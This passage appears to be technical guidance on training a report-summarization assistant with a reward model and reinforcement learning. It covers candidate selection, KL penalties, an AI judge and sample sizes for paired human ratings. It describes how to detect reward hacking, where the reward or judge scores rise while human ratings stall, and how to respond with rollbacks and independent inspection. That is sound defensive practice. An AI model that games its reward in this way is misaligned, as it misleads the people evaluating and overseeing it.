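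Each human figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the fall at 256 candidates could be chance. But there is no sign of a useful gain beyond 16 candidates, although both automatic scores keep rising. The team should read the summaries chosen from 256 candidates, then retrain the reward model with added comparisons that penalize whatever has gone wrong. If that doesn't help, the team can tune the assistant on the summaries chosen from 16 candidates and leave out reinforcement learning.

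If the reward model passes, training can begin with a KL penalty, and the team should save versions regularly. For each saved version, the team should track length, copying and the share of serious defects mentioned, and run the AI judge on thousands of summaries. People should also rate summaries of the same random sample of reports from the new version and the last approved one. If the differences between paired ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, 100 pairs measure the average change with a standard error of 2. If the judge's score differences have a correlation of 0.5 with the human ones, using them as well gives the same standard error with about 75 pairs. If the correlation falls to 0.3 during training, the team needs about 91 pairs, and the drop is a reason to check whether the judge has begun to overrate something.

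When the reward rises but the human ratings stop improving, the team should return to the version people rated highest. It can then collect comparisons of the newest outputs, add them to the old ones, retrain the reward model and restart training from the supervised model. Before release, inspectors who supplied none of the training comparisons should check the final summaries claim by claim against reports the team has not used before.
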